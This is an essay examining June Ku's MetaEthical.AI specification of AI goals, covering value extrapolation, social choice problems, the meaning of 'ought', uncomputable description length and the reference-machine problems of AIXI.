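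Enoch's argument is about what makes something good, so an engineer could perhaps ignore it. A participant in *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's 1994 paper, wasn't sure how relevant the paper was to Yudkowsky's proposal. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of our desires could still use improved desires as the best available guide to those facts. Ku can't give this answer, because on her theory a person ought to value whatever the extrapolation produces.

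Unlike the theorists Enoch criticizes, she can answer that the person's own standards call for the improvement. If Leo thinks he should want only what he would still want when calm, the program isn't imposing an outside ideal on him. But this answer again raises Watson's question of why a higher-order desire should outrank an ordinary one. Sobel notes that Michael Smith had raised much the same difficulty.

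Agential identity fits Sobel's analogy well, since it discounts the toothpaste. Likelihood doesn't fit as well, because how likely someone is ever to taste a flavour has no bearing on whether they like it. We would want some other justification for giving Ana's likelier futures more weight.

### Simulating the whole person

The main alternative to Ku's program lets a simulated person define the goal. Christiano (2012) did not think that *A formalization of indirect normativity* solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it gave the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, the proposal is to model one human brain, specify an environment in which it can reflect for centuries, and adopt whatever utility function it comes up with. Like "the number of primes smaller than 2^(2^100)", this goal is easy to state but far too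 hard to compute exactly. Ku objects that simulating an entire person includes their biases along with their moral reasoning. Over the centuries, the person might stagnate, go subtly insane in such strange surroundings, or develop values that no longer reflect the original person's. She would rather identify the process of moral reasoning and extrapolate only that. Christiano's approach has the advantage of needing no theory of what values are, because the simulated person can study metaethics and change their mind. This is attractive if, as *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* argues, metaethics is still unsolved and we should be uncertain about it for now. The two approaches are also closer than Ku's criticism suggests. Since she gave up on extracting the standards and applying them directly, her program also has to simulate people with all their biases, and it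 relies on the weights to discount the bad results. If her metaethics is wrong, those weights will discount the wrong futures, whereas Christiano's simulated person might at least notice the mistake.

### From one person to everyone

The last step applies the same method to people instead of continuations. The program restates each person's values in terms of events in the world, so that Ana and Ben can disagree about the same fire, and then merges everyone's utility functions with a social welfare function. *Social choice using moral metrics* proposes inferring people's moral systems and defining a distance between them, which could make Ku's "center of gravity" more literal.

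*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) objects to projects of this kind on the grounds that society has no single overall ethical view for an AI to adopt. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and different decisions give different results. Ku includes only adult humans and measures their views by reading their brains. She can defend these choices, but she can't derive them from the combined values of humanity, because she has to make them before the program can combine any values.

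Combining rankings also has mathematical limits. Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three outcomes, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into an overall ranking and also meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, the overall ranking should put X above Y. Whether it puts X above Y should depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person should always get their way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, some people, most prominently the economist Amartya Sen, concluded that rankings alone contain too little information for good social choices.

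A reader of Ku's summary found two flaws in her version that illustrate Sen's point. One concerns gambles. Suppose everyone would most like to end a certain disease, would next prefer to halve the number of cases, and would least like to do nothing. The AI can halve the cases for certain, or it can take a 50% chance of ending the disease and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Here are two sets of utilities that agree with everyone's ranking:

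| Utilities | End it | Halve it | Nothing | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | halve it |
| Bold | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5 | take the gamble |

An AI that knows only the ranking can't tell which of these sets of utilities describes people, so it can't decide. Ku called this a "nice catch" and said she would have to make her utility functions rank lotteries as well as outcomes. If Ana is indifferent between halving the cases for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of ending the disease and a 10% chance of changing nothing, then halving the cases has a utility of 0.9 for her, on a scale where changing nothing is 0 and ending the disease is 1.

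This repair would also require a new social welfare function that doesn't count positions in a ranking. There are infinitely many lotteries between any two outcomes, so a Borda count would never finish.

The reader also objected that the compromise depends on how the program divides the world into outcomes. Suppose seven people are deciding how to use a piece of land. Five rank a library first, then a park, then a car park. The other two rank the park first, then the car park, then the library. The library wins by the Borda count.

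Suppose the program's model of the world treats a car park with black tarmac and one with grey tarmac as separate outcomes, though nobody cares about the colour. Each person now gives an outcome one point for every outcome they rank below it and half a point for every outcome they consider equally good.

| Outcome | One kind of car park | Two kinds of car park |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 10 | 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 15 |
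| Park | 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 | 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16 |
| Car park | 5 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 | 5.5 for each colour |

The park now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. All seven people prefer the park to the extra car park, but only five prefer the library to it, so adding the car park raises the park's score by seven points and the library's by only five. The same could happen when the program combines Ana's continuations.

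Ku replied that her initial version takes the ontology as given. This gives a single answer, but leaves open why we should accept it over the answer from an equally accurate model with different categories. The program could merge any outcomes that nobody distinguishes, which would solve the tarmac problem unless even one person slightly preferred black.

Her repair for gambles might help more here. Once people's utilities are numbers, the program can average them without counting how many outcomes lie in between, so the colour of the tarmac no longer matters. The economist John Harsanyi argued for such an average. *Harsanyi's Simple Proof of Utilitarianism* explains that he asked what someone would rationally prefer for society if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's place, and concluded that they would want to maximise the mean of everyone's utilities.

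But preferences over lotteries don't put different people's values on a common scale. Suppose that under one plan Ana would lose her home and Ben and Leo would each be saved a minute's walk to the shops, and that the only alternative is to change nothing. If the program scores each person's better option as 1 and the worse one as 0, the plan wins by 2 to 1. To prevent this, the program would have to determine that losing a home matters more to Ana than a minute's walk does to Ben and Leo. Ku's causal models would let it compare their brains in every physical detail, but it would still need a rule for which differences between brains show how much something matters.

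## What moral words mean, read from the speaker's thinking

Suppose the program reports that Ana's own standards favour giving up pork. She could believe the report and still ask whether she ought to give it up. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Ku has to explain that step, because all the earlier stages produce only facts about brains.

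Her answer is that the meaning of the word supplies the missing step. When Ana says "ought", she refers to whatever satisfies the standards she implicitly appeals to when she reflects. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* claims that by working out what these standards imply "we arrive at what we should do". The argument has four lines:

1. When Ana says "ought", she refers to whatever satisfies the standards she appeals to when she reflects.
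2. Giving up pork satisfies those standards better than the alternatives do.
3. So if Ana says "I ought to give up pork", she says something true.
4. So Ana ought to give up pork.

The earlier stages of the program supply the second line. The step from the third line to the fourth is safe as long as whoever takes it uses "ought" as Ana does. That leaves the first line, which is a claim about meaning. On that claim, as in Yudkowsky's account of "right", Ana's standards determine what "ought" refers to, but she may be thinking only about pigs when she uses the word.

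Ku thinks philosophy consists of conceptual analysis, which turns an unclear question into a well-defined empirical or mathematical one, and reasoning about what we ought to do, feel or believe. The first line of the argument is conceptual analysis, and the simulated Anas do the moral reasoning.

### Testing the first line on one speaker

One could check whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in the code, as Ku suggested, by modeling when a speaker applies the word and when they take it back, finding the rule that best explains the pattern, and comparing that rule with the code.

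Ruth is a nurse who says that doctors ought not to help dying patients end their lives. Her reason is that relatives might pressure the patients. With a causal model of her brain, the program can change one thing at a time and test whether she still says it. The table shows what Ruth does in four such simulations, and what she would do under each of four possible rules for "ought not".

| Change | Ruth | What her colleagues condemn | What revolts her | What exposes patients to pressure | What her standards count against |
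|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues come to approve | keeps it | withdraws it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| A drug removes her revulsion | keeps it | keeps it | withdraws it | keeps it | keeps it |
| She learns that safeguards prevent nearly all pressure | withdraws it | keeps it | keeps it | withdraws it | withdraws it |
| She notices that she lets patients refuse a ventilator, though relatives could press them to do that too | withdraws it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | withdraws it |

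Only the last rule gets all four right. The rule about pressure fails in the final row because Ruth's beliefs about pressure haven't changed. She has noticed that she treats similar cases differently, and she says her old principle was too strict, not that she has begun to use "ought" in a new sense. So "ought" didn't refer to what protects patients from pressure, even though that was the only reason she gave.

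The last rule could be made to fit whatever Ruth did. If she had followed her colleagues, we could have said that trusting colleagues was one of her standards. To test the rule, the program has to identify her standards first, from how she revises her values in other parts of her life, and then predict how she will use "ought". Suppose it finds that she tries to learn the relevant facts and to treat like cases alike. If she still kept her judgment after thinking about ventilators, then either the program misread her standards or her "ought" refers to something else.

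Ruth will also sometimes misuse the word. After a night shift, she might say that doctors ought to do whatever gets everyone home sooner, then take it back at breakfast. The program has to count one of these statements as a mistake, so it must balance simplicity against charity, as it did for Ben and his umbrella.

If the concept and the code don't match, the code may be wrong. But Ku adds that in some cases we may be the ones who ought to revise our concept. It makes sense to allow for this, since people have had to revise many other concepts. But "ought" is the word in dispute, so the program would have to rely on one reading of it to decide whether to keep that reading. Ku hopes for a theory that would eventually correct itself as long as it started out adequate. She also wants the AI to show its work and solve unrelated philosophical problems, so that people can judge both. Those checks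 might expose a blunder, but an AI could do well on puzzles about knowledge or time and still be wrong about "ought".

### Jackson's folk morality

The closest view in academic philosophy is the moral functionalism of Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. In *Moral Functionalism*, they model it on a theory that words like "pain" and "belief" get their meanings from their roles in folk psychology, our everyday theory of the mind. Moral words likewise get their meanings from their roles in folk morality. An act is right if it has whatever property plays the "right" role there.

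Claims about rightness that nearly everyone accepts define the role. People call it right to save a life when doing so requires no sacrifice. They think two acts can't differ in rightness unless they also differ in some other way. If they judge an act right, they prefer it to the alternatives, other things being equal. "Right" refers to the property that makes these claims true, just as "fire" referred to whatever made most of Ana's beliefs about fire true.

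Jackson distinguishes current folk morality from "mature" folk morality, the theory people would hold after debate and critical reflection. Ku's view resembles the mature version, except that she reads the standards from one brain at a time, so she doesn't have to assume that everyone's reflection would end in the same theory. Jackson can more easily explain how Ruth and a colleague can argue about the same thing, because on his view they both use a word whose meaning comes from a theory they share.

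### Muehlhauser's empathic metaethics

Luke Muehlhauser sees little hope of finding the one true theory of morality by sorting through commonplaces. In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), he compares moral disputes to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience. An "austere" metaethicist treats moral words the same way. If the writer Sam Harris says that by "better" he means whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures, we can use evidence to compare a welfare state with a religious dictatorship.

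This doesn't help someone who wants to do what is right but can't say what they mean by "right". Muehlhauser suspects that no definition people offer matches what they mean, because they can't see it by introspection. An "empathic" metaethicist would help them by decoding the cognitive algorithms that made them ask the question. Muehlhauser admitted in 2011 that nobody knew the details of how to do this, partly because neuroscience was incomplete. Ku proposes those details in his program.

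Muehlhauser returned to the subject years later in *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics*, adapted from a report for his employer, the Open Philanthropy Project. He treats his own moral judgments as forecasts of what he would value after a long process of idealization. To make the forecast concrete, he imagines thousands of simulated copies of himself. They learn facts, consider arguments, have experiences in different orders and talk with copies of people who disagree with him. At the end they advise him on what to value and explain why, but he can reject their advice.

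He treats his current intuitions as evidence about the result. Some come from his moral principles and others from "error processes", such as an inborn disgust at spiders that he doesn't endorse. Like a scientist fitting a curve to noisy measurements, he tries neither to fit every intuition nor to ignore them all. He would also practise by making forecasts he can check, such as what he will think about a case in two months.

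Ruth could do some of this without a brain scan. She could ask what she would think about assisted dying if she had grown up in a country where it was common, and whether that influence would seem legitimate to her. But the method depends on her assumptions about which intuitions are errors. If the errors are large and all in the same direction, collecting more intuitions won't reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result about observing behaviour. Ku tries to say what such forecasts of what someone would think are about, and Muehlhauser offers a way to make them.

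### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave what became the standard argument against defining "good". If someone knows that Fred is an unmarried man, it makes no sense for them to wonder whether he is a bachelor. But someone who knows that an act is pleasant can sensibly wonder whether it is good, so "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". Moore thought the same argument applied to any definition in terms of natural facts. Ruth can grant that her standards favour letting doctors help, and then ask whether letting them help would be right.

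Muehlhauser replies, following Yudkowsky, that what we mean by "good" is so complicated, and so hidden from us, that any short definition will leave out some of what we care about. The question therefore feels open whichever one we try. This is a good reply to someone who defines "good" as "pleasant", but it doesn't quite protect Ku, since "whatever satisfies my standards" is also a short definition.

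She can answer that people often can't recognise the rules they follow. English speakers say "a little old house" and not "an old little house", yet many would hesitate if shown a correct statement of the rule for ordering adjectives. Their hesitation doesn't show that they follow some other rule. Similarly, Ruth's doubt about Ku's definition may not show that the definition is wrong.

Ruth might also have a good reason to ask. She may suspect that the program misread her standards, or want to test one of them against the rest. Either way, an AI should give her reasons, such as the evidence about safeguards and the comparison with ventilators, rather than tell her that her brain implies the answer. If Ku is right, these reasons should usually persuade her. If Ruth understood them all and agreed that all her standards support the conclusion, Ku would say she had nothing left to ask.

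That seems plausible for Ruth, but less so for someone in *Brave New World* whose standards all come from conditioning. We can see a further question about such a person even if they can't, and each of us can wonder whether we are in the same position. Moore's argument shows that Ku's definition isn't obvious to people who know the word, but it doesn't refute the definition. She has to defend it by showing how well it explains the way they use the word.

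### Moral Twin Earth

If people from Putnam's Twin Earth visited us and said that water isn't H2O, we would soon realise that they used the word for a different liquid and that we had nothing to argue about. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a planet where the outcome seems different. Its people use "right" as we do, to decide how to act and whom to blame. But the consequences of acts ultimately govern how people on Earth use the word, while duties govern its use on the other planet, perhaps because people there feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do.

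Suppose we say it is right to kill one person to save five, and people on another planet say it isn't. Most philosophers who consider the case feel that the two sides disagree. But if "right" refers on each planet to whatever meets that planet's standards, both claims could be true.

Horgan and Timmons first used the case against Richard Boyd, who held that "right" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word in a way that makes our beliefs about it more accurate over time. They later used it against Jackson's moral functionalism. Ku's view is more vulnerable than either, because the problem can arise between two people on Earth. If Ruth's standards differ from her colleague Sam's, "doctors ought to help" could be true when she says it and false when he does.

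She could say that people can disagree about what to do without contradicting each other. If one friend says "Let's go to the pub" and the other says "No, let's go home", neither has said anything false, but they can't both get their way. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) found that ordinary people treat some moral disagreements similarly. When participants read about moral judgments by people from very different cultures, they tended to say that the two sides disagreed, but not that at least one must be mistaken.

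Another answer could draw on the "conceptual ethics" of normativity, which McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, describe as assessing the normative words and concepts we use and possible alternatives to them. Ku could say that the two planets disagree about which notion of "right" ought to guide decisions. That would be a real dispute, but she would then have to say whose standards govern *that* "ought".

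Janice Dowell (2016) rejects this evidence, arguing that knowing how to use our own moral words doesn't qualify us to judge what an imaginary community means by theirs. Her argument helps Jackson more than Ku, because Ruth and Sam speak the same language and work on the same ward.

Laura and François Schroeter offer a theory on which Ruth and Sam would be talking about the same thing. On this theory, speakers take one another, and their own past selves, to be talking about the same thing when they say "right", and the word refers to whatever makes the best sense of this shared tradition as a whole. Ku could replace her own theory with this one, but the tradition might be corrupt. Neil Sinhababu imagines a tradition in which hostility to equality becomes so entrenched that "right" comes to refer to protecting the advantages of the rich.

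The choice affects what the AI does less than one might expect. If Ruth and Sam want incompatible policies, the program has to combine their rankings whether or not their moral claims contradict each other. But if Ruth means that Sam is mistaken, and would still mean it after learning that his standards differ from hers, a theory on which both are right is wrong about what she means.

### Can a theory of meaning justify a moral conclusion?

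Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, challenge the use of arguments like the four lines about Ana, focusing mainly on Boyd's theory. They accept that a theory of meaning, together with the facts about what a moral word refers to, can imply a moral conclusion, but they deny that this gives us a good reason to believe the conclusion. They offer three explanations of why it doesn't.

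One problem is that the argument conflicts with a commitment speakers already have. People don't normally accept that a property makes acts right until they have checked its moral relevance. They might look at whether acts they consider right have the property, judge the property directly, or look for principles that fit their judgments. A good theory of what "right" means should fit this habit. But arguing from Boyd's theory means skipping the check, so the evidence that supports the theory also counts against using it this way.

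Another is that the argument assumes some of what it is supposed to prove. At a zoo, we see animals that look like zebras and conclude that they are zebras. It follows that they aren't mules with painted stripes, but looking at them gave us no new evidence of that, because we had to assume it to trust their appearance. Similarly, philosophers often support a theory of what "right" means by showing that it gives sensible verdicts, such as that donating to charity is right. They can't then use the theory as evidence that donating is right.

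The last objection is that the theory of meaning is an unnecessary step, because the moral judgments that support it also directly support the moral conclusion drawn from it. For comparison, suppose Jones kicks a ball between two white posts. We may infer that he has scored a goal and therefore that a football match is going on, but the kick is direct evidence of a match, even if the referee disallows the goal.

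Hambly and Yeo think all three problems affect the version of moral functionalism based on current folk morality. The mature version may avoid the first two because reflection can include the missing check, but it is still a detour. Ku's proposal should fare much like the mature version, because when the program simulates Ruth thinking about safeguards and ventilators, she checks which properties matter.

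The best reply to the detour objection is that Ku offers the theory mainly to tell an AI what to look for, not as evidence. If a cook tells an assistant to follow the recipe in a certain notebook, the instruction isn't evidence about how much salt to use, but the assistant needs it to find out. The simulated Ruth's reasons provide the justification. The real Ruth can also learn from them secondhand, since Hambly and Yeo accept that we can rely on an oracle's word if the oracle, or someone else, has done the moral checking.

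This reply creates a problem for anyone testing the code. If engineers trust the code because it classifies torture as wrong, they can't then cite that output as new evidence that torture is wrong. They might hope that success in clear cases would justify trusting the code about assisted dying, as someone might test a thermometer in ice and boiling water before using it on soup. That would be reasonable if they had independent grounds for the clear verdicts and expected the same process to work in the hard case. Hambly and Yeo doubt that this inference works if the engineers merely assumed the clear verdicts.

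An example in their paper suggests a way to get such grounds without first settling what "ought" means. A dart player is aiming at one of two overlapping shapes, a hexagon or an oval. If most of the player's overhand throws land in the overlap, we can say that overhand throwing is reliable without knowing which shape is the target. Similarly, if all plausible theories imply that we should help someone when we lose nothing by it, engineers can favour ways of reflecting that lead to this conclusion. This approach helps much less where the theories conflict, which is where people would most want the program's help.

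### Do ordinary speakers treat morality as objective?

Moore's argument and Moral Twin Earth rely on how philosophers react to examples. Since the 2000s, psychologists have asked non-philosophers whether moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone thinks.

Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) gave American students statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. They asked whether each statement was true, false or an opinion, and whether someone who disagreed with the student must be mistaken. The students treated ethical statements as slightly less objective than factual ones, but much more objective than statements about conventions or taste. But their answers varied a lot by topic. They were far more likely to see an objective truth about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday than about abortion or assisted dying.

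Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) tested whether people's judgments about a moral disagreement depend on who is disagreeing. Students read about a man who kills his child because he finds the child unattractive, and about someone who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. Two people gave opposite verdicts on each act, and the students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of them must be wrong. The average was about 5.4 when both people came from the students' own culture, about 4.4 when one belonged to an isolated warrior society, and about 3.2 when one was an alien whose main aim was to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. Similar effects appeared among students in Singapore. These results fit Yudkowsky's and Ku's views well, since both expect human standards to overlap much more with one another than with an alien's.

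Later studies have found less belief in objectivity. Jordan Theriault and colleagues (2017) used a wider range of moral statements and found that people saw them as more like preferences than facts. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020) worried that earlier participants had misunderstood the questions, so they explained the possible answers and tested whether people understood them. In their main study of Americans recruited online, most participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought the truth of a moral claim depended both on their own beliefs and on those of their culture.

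Pölzler, Lieuwe Zijlstra and Jacob Dijkstra (2022) instead asked people about moral progress, knowledge and error. Most didn't think these were objective in the way that scientific progress, knowledge and error are. The result also held in a sample of philosophers and philosophy students. Hambly and Yeo think metaethics should start from some basic data, including the claim that people can be mistaken about morality, individually and collectively. The survey's respondents could still accept this claim, because someone can be mistaken by their own standards, as Ruth was about ventilators.

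People's answers also depend on context. Matthew Fisher and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people discuss controversial questions online, some to win and others to learn. Those who argued to win were afterwards more likely to say that the question had one objectively correct answer. David Moss and Lance Bush (2020) argue that most participants in this kind of research don't interpret the questions as researchers intend, which makes all the percentages doubtful.

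For Ku's purposes, these surveys are indirect evidence at best, because they record people's opinions about moral claims rather than the standards they apply when they reason. Someone may say that morality is a matter of opinion, then argue with a neighbour as if the neighbour had made a mistake, and the program would try to explain the arguing. But the effects of topic and context are worrying, because they suggest that one person might not always follow the same rule when using a moral word.

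### One reading of "ought" for everyone?

Ku's theory can accommodate some variation between speakers. "I" refers to Ruth when she says it and to Sam when he does, but both follow the same rule. "Ought" could also follow a single rule that picks out different things because people's standards differ.

The theory would be harder to defend if people followed different rules. Suppose Sam uses "ought" only for what God commands, and if he lost his faith, he would say that nobody ought to do anything. On Ku's reading, we could treat obedience to God as one of Sam's standards and simulate how he would revise his values if there were no God. But Sam might insist that the revised values wouldn't be what he now calls right. If he is correct about his own usage and there is no God, his "ought" refers to nothing. Another colleague may use the word only to express annoyance, without meaning to refer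 to anything.

Muehlhauser's pluralism would let each person keep their own reading of "ought". Ku could build this into her program by supplying several theories of the word and testing each against each speaker, as in the table for Ruth. The program would then need a policy for people like Sam. It could still calculate what he would value after reflection and include this in the goal, and he might welcome the results. But the four-line argument would no longer apply to him, so Ku would need some other reason to say he ought to hold those values.

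## What an executable but uncomputable specification can establish

You would have to change Ku's program to give Sam a different theory of "ought" from Ruth's, and a critic could point to which procedures. Few proposals in moral philosophy are definite enough for a critic to do that. But nobody can run the program on a person, so it is less obvious what Ku gained by writing it.

### The program as written

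Code in setlX, the language Ku used, can be very compact. A programmer can compute the prime numbers up to 100 in one line, by taking the set of whole numbers from 2 to 100 and removing every product of two of its members. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku explains that she had long experience of programming but little of writing mathematics, and that the language came with a compiler to check for bugs. She says one could see the code as just another notation for a theory that philosophers would normally state in mathematical logic.

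The entry function, `metaethical_ai_u`, takes as input the causal models of the world and of the brains in it. The procedure `implemented_by` matches each brain with a decision algorithm.

In 2019 Ku estimated that about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, and these tests mostly covered the easier procedures in simple cases. Code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. She thought it would help to replace procedures that are too slow to run with stand-ins that return a fixed answer. For example, a test of the last step could merge three invented rankings instead of waiting for the program to extrapolate anyone's values.

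The umbrella device with two registers illustrates what a small test can find. It has four states, so there are 4^4 = 256 ways to translate them into the four decision states, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Sixteen satisfy the implementation condition. Fourteen of these translate different device states into the same decision state. The other two are the intended translation and the one that reverses both labels. A programmer who had thought only of the intended translation would learn from the test that the condition allows another, but not which of them is right.

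With ten registers, the device has 1,024 states, and there are about 3 × 10^616 ways to translate them into the same four decision states. Every extra register squares the number. Ku expects computational demands on this scale and describes the program's complexity as possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential". She still counts it as computable, apart from one component, because a computer with enough time and memory would eventually finish. She made this claim before she agreed to let utility functions rank lotteries. There are infinitely many lotteries, so the revised program would need some finite way to represent them.

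### Why nobody can compute the shortest description

The exception is Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a procedure could take any string of bits and return the length of the shortest program that prints it. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, runs the procedure on each one, and prints the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs up to that length.

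The second program consists of the measuring procedure and a few extra instructions, perhaps 10,000 bits in all. This 10,000-bit program would therefore print a string that supposedly requires a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the measuring procedure can't exist. A longer procedure would lead to the same contradiction, since we could replace "a million" with a far larger number by adding only a few bits.

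We can't always find the shortest program that prints a string by trying all the short ones, because some of them run forever and no general method can identify which. If we run them all side by side, each one that prints the string gives us an upper limit on the string's complexity. But if that limit fell from 5,000 bits to 4,990 and stayed there for a century, we still might not know whether it would fall again.

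Ku suggests replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a finite approximation. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed one that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Here is how it might score two descriptions of Leo's brain, which attribute different values to him:

| Description | Length in bits | Steps to run | Length plus log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 2^40 | 1,040 |
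| Second | 1,020 | 2^10 | 1,030 |

The first description is shorter, but the second scores better on Levin's measure, so the approximation can change which values the program attributes to Leo. If Kolmogorov complexity is the correct standard, this change is an error, and we have no general way to tell how large such errors are. If Levin's measure is the correct standard, there is no error, but Ku would have to explain why the speed of a description is relevant to Leo's values. She could say that useful explanations have to be quick to work out, but that sounds like a fact about the people who need explanations rather than about Leo's values.

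### What writing the code revealed

Ku says that early on she often expected a component to be easy to define, then found that it needed more philosophical work. Later the gaps became mostly technical, and eventually she found none. When she started writing tests, she found more bugs, but most were minor enough that a sympathetic programmer could have worked out what she meant.

An executable specification makes missing definitions easier to notice than an essay does. An essayist can write that we should discount changes in value caused by distortion, and readers may not notice that distortion is undefined. A program that calls an undefined procedure stops with an error. Ku also had to specify the inputs and outputs of every component, and each stage had to produce output that the next could use.

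A program can run without errors and still be wrong. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers against the related mistake of calling a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assuming that it understands something. He suggested giving it a meaningless name like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still tell what it did. The same test would be useful for a procedure called `implemented_by`, since the name doesn't establish that the algorithm it returns is the person's.

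The code compiled despite the flaw about gambles, because a ranking of outcomes is a well-defined object. A reader of the English outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, noticed the problem, which suggests that the readable version may have been as important as the code for finding conceptual errors.

Ku hopes that she has largely turned the philosophical problems into an engineering problem. She has a good reason for wanting to, since she trusts our civilization to make progress on well-defined technical problems more than she trusts it to get philosophy right. But engineers can solve the problem without finding out whether it was the right one. She accepts that parts of her theory may need replacing, and hopes it will be "more like replacing Newtonian mechanics than phlogiston". Newton's laws are still a good approximation, whereas chemists completely gave up the idea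 of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. Successful tests would not rule out either outcome for her theory.

The forum post *Formal alignment: what it is, and some proposals* gives another reason to want a formal goal. If someone states a goal exactly, there is an objective answer to whether pursuing it with unlimited ability would turn out well, and it doesn't depend on which AI pursues the goal. MetaEthical.AI seems to have this advantage too. A commenter thought otherwise because it describes the machinery of an agent, but the agents Ku describes are the people whose values the program reads. Still, an answer can be objective without anyone knowing it, and people have to judge what would count as turning out well.

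### What happened to AIXI

AIXI, the earlier ideal in Ku's comparison, gave researchers a definition of optimal behaviour in an unknown world that was precise enough for proofs. It also led to a working program, a rough approximation built in 2011 by Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter. The program considers only a limited class of environments and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man without being given the rules.

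A scaled-down version of Ku's program would be harder to evaluate than the program Veness and colleagues built, whose success they could measure by the reward it earned. No such score exists for guesses about Ana's values, because the correct answer is what Ku's program is supposed to find.

Later proofs revealed a weakness in AIXI. AIXI gives more weight to environments that shorter programs generate, so it needs a reference machine, the general-purpose computer on which we measure program lengths. Changing this machine has only a limited effect on compression and prediction, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such limit can be guaranteed for AIXI.

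One of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes AIXI indifferent to all its actions. Suppose AIXI lives for a single step and can choose 0 or 1. We design a machine whose programs all begin with an extra bit. If the bit is 0, the program receives AIXI's action unchanged, and if it is 1, the program receives the opposite action. Every program of the first kind has an equally long counterpart of the second kind, so AIXI expects the same reward from either action. The method works for any fixed lifetime, with one extra bit for each step. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, and the result no longer holds if AIXI lives longer than the machine's designer planned for.

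Their other construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy. Suppose the policy is to stay in a room where the reward is 0.2 at every step, on a scale from 0 to 1. We choose a machine that gives a lot of weight to a world that looks normal while AIXI stays in the room but gives it zero reward forever if it leaves. With suitable numbers, AIXI assigns this world a weight of 1/1.1, or about 91%, and the ordinary possibilities the other 9%. Even if leaving would certainly earn the maximum reward in an ordinary world, the expected reward for leaving is only about 0.09, which is less than 0.2, so AIXI stays.

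AIXI can't discover its mistake, because the two kinds of world look identical as long as it stays in the room. A system that only makes predictions eventually sees what happens and corrects itself, but an agent learns only about the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter call a prior that causes this dogmatic, because the expectation of hell keeps AIXI following an arbitrary policy.

These results weaken several earlier claims about AIXI. It has the highest possible score on the formal measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, but that measure also depends on the reference machine, and the same AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different one. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property in the class of all computable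 environments. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though it may still serve as a gold standard.

Making AIXI computable doesn't remove the problem. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a prior that prevents AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action. More exploration does help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible world at random, weighted by how strongly it believes in each, and acts for a while as if that world were real. An AIXI that did this would eventually leave the room. But it would be a different agent from the one Hutter defined, so the original ideal needed correcting.

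### Would Ku's program depend on the machine?

Ku's program also measures the lengths of descriptions, so it needs a reference machine. The room example doesn't apply directly, because her program starts with a complete causal model of each brain and doesn't have to act to learn more.

In another way, its position is worse. When a system predicts the weather, a bias toward one theory fades as observations accumulate, because the theories eventually predict different things. The competing readings of Leo always make the same predictions, so no amount of observation or exploration can remove a bias that comes from the machine.

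We can at least say how large a lead would be safe. Suppose changing from one machine to another alters the length of any description by at most c bits. The change could lengthen the leading description by c bits and shorten its rival by c bits, so a reading that leads by more than 2c bits on one machine also leads on the other. If c is 2,000, a lead of 4,001 bits is enough. In Ben's case, the mistake and the thrill differed by only five bits.

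An AI could use several reference machines and trust only the values it would attribute to a person under all of them. But someone would have to choose the machines, and for any reading of the person's values that fits, we can design a machine that gives that reading the shortest description. Leike and Hutter note that researchers have looked for a natural reference machine and are not close to finding one. Most people would reject the absurd machines without a theory, just as they would reject the one that keeps AIXI in its room by making it expect disaster if it leaves. It is harder to choose between machines that seem equally reasonable but lead to different answers about whether Leo wants to smoke.

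The history of AIXI is a good argument for writing exact specifications. Hutter introduced it in 2000, Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it doesn't always learn to act optimally, and more drastic results followed in 2015. Nobody could have proved these results about a vague description of a perfectly intelligent agent. Ku's specification is also exact enough for such work, but mathematicians don't seem to have studied it as much.

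### A robot that tests its own logic

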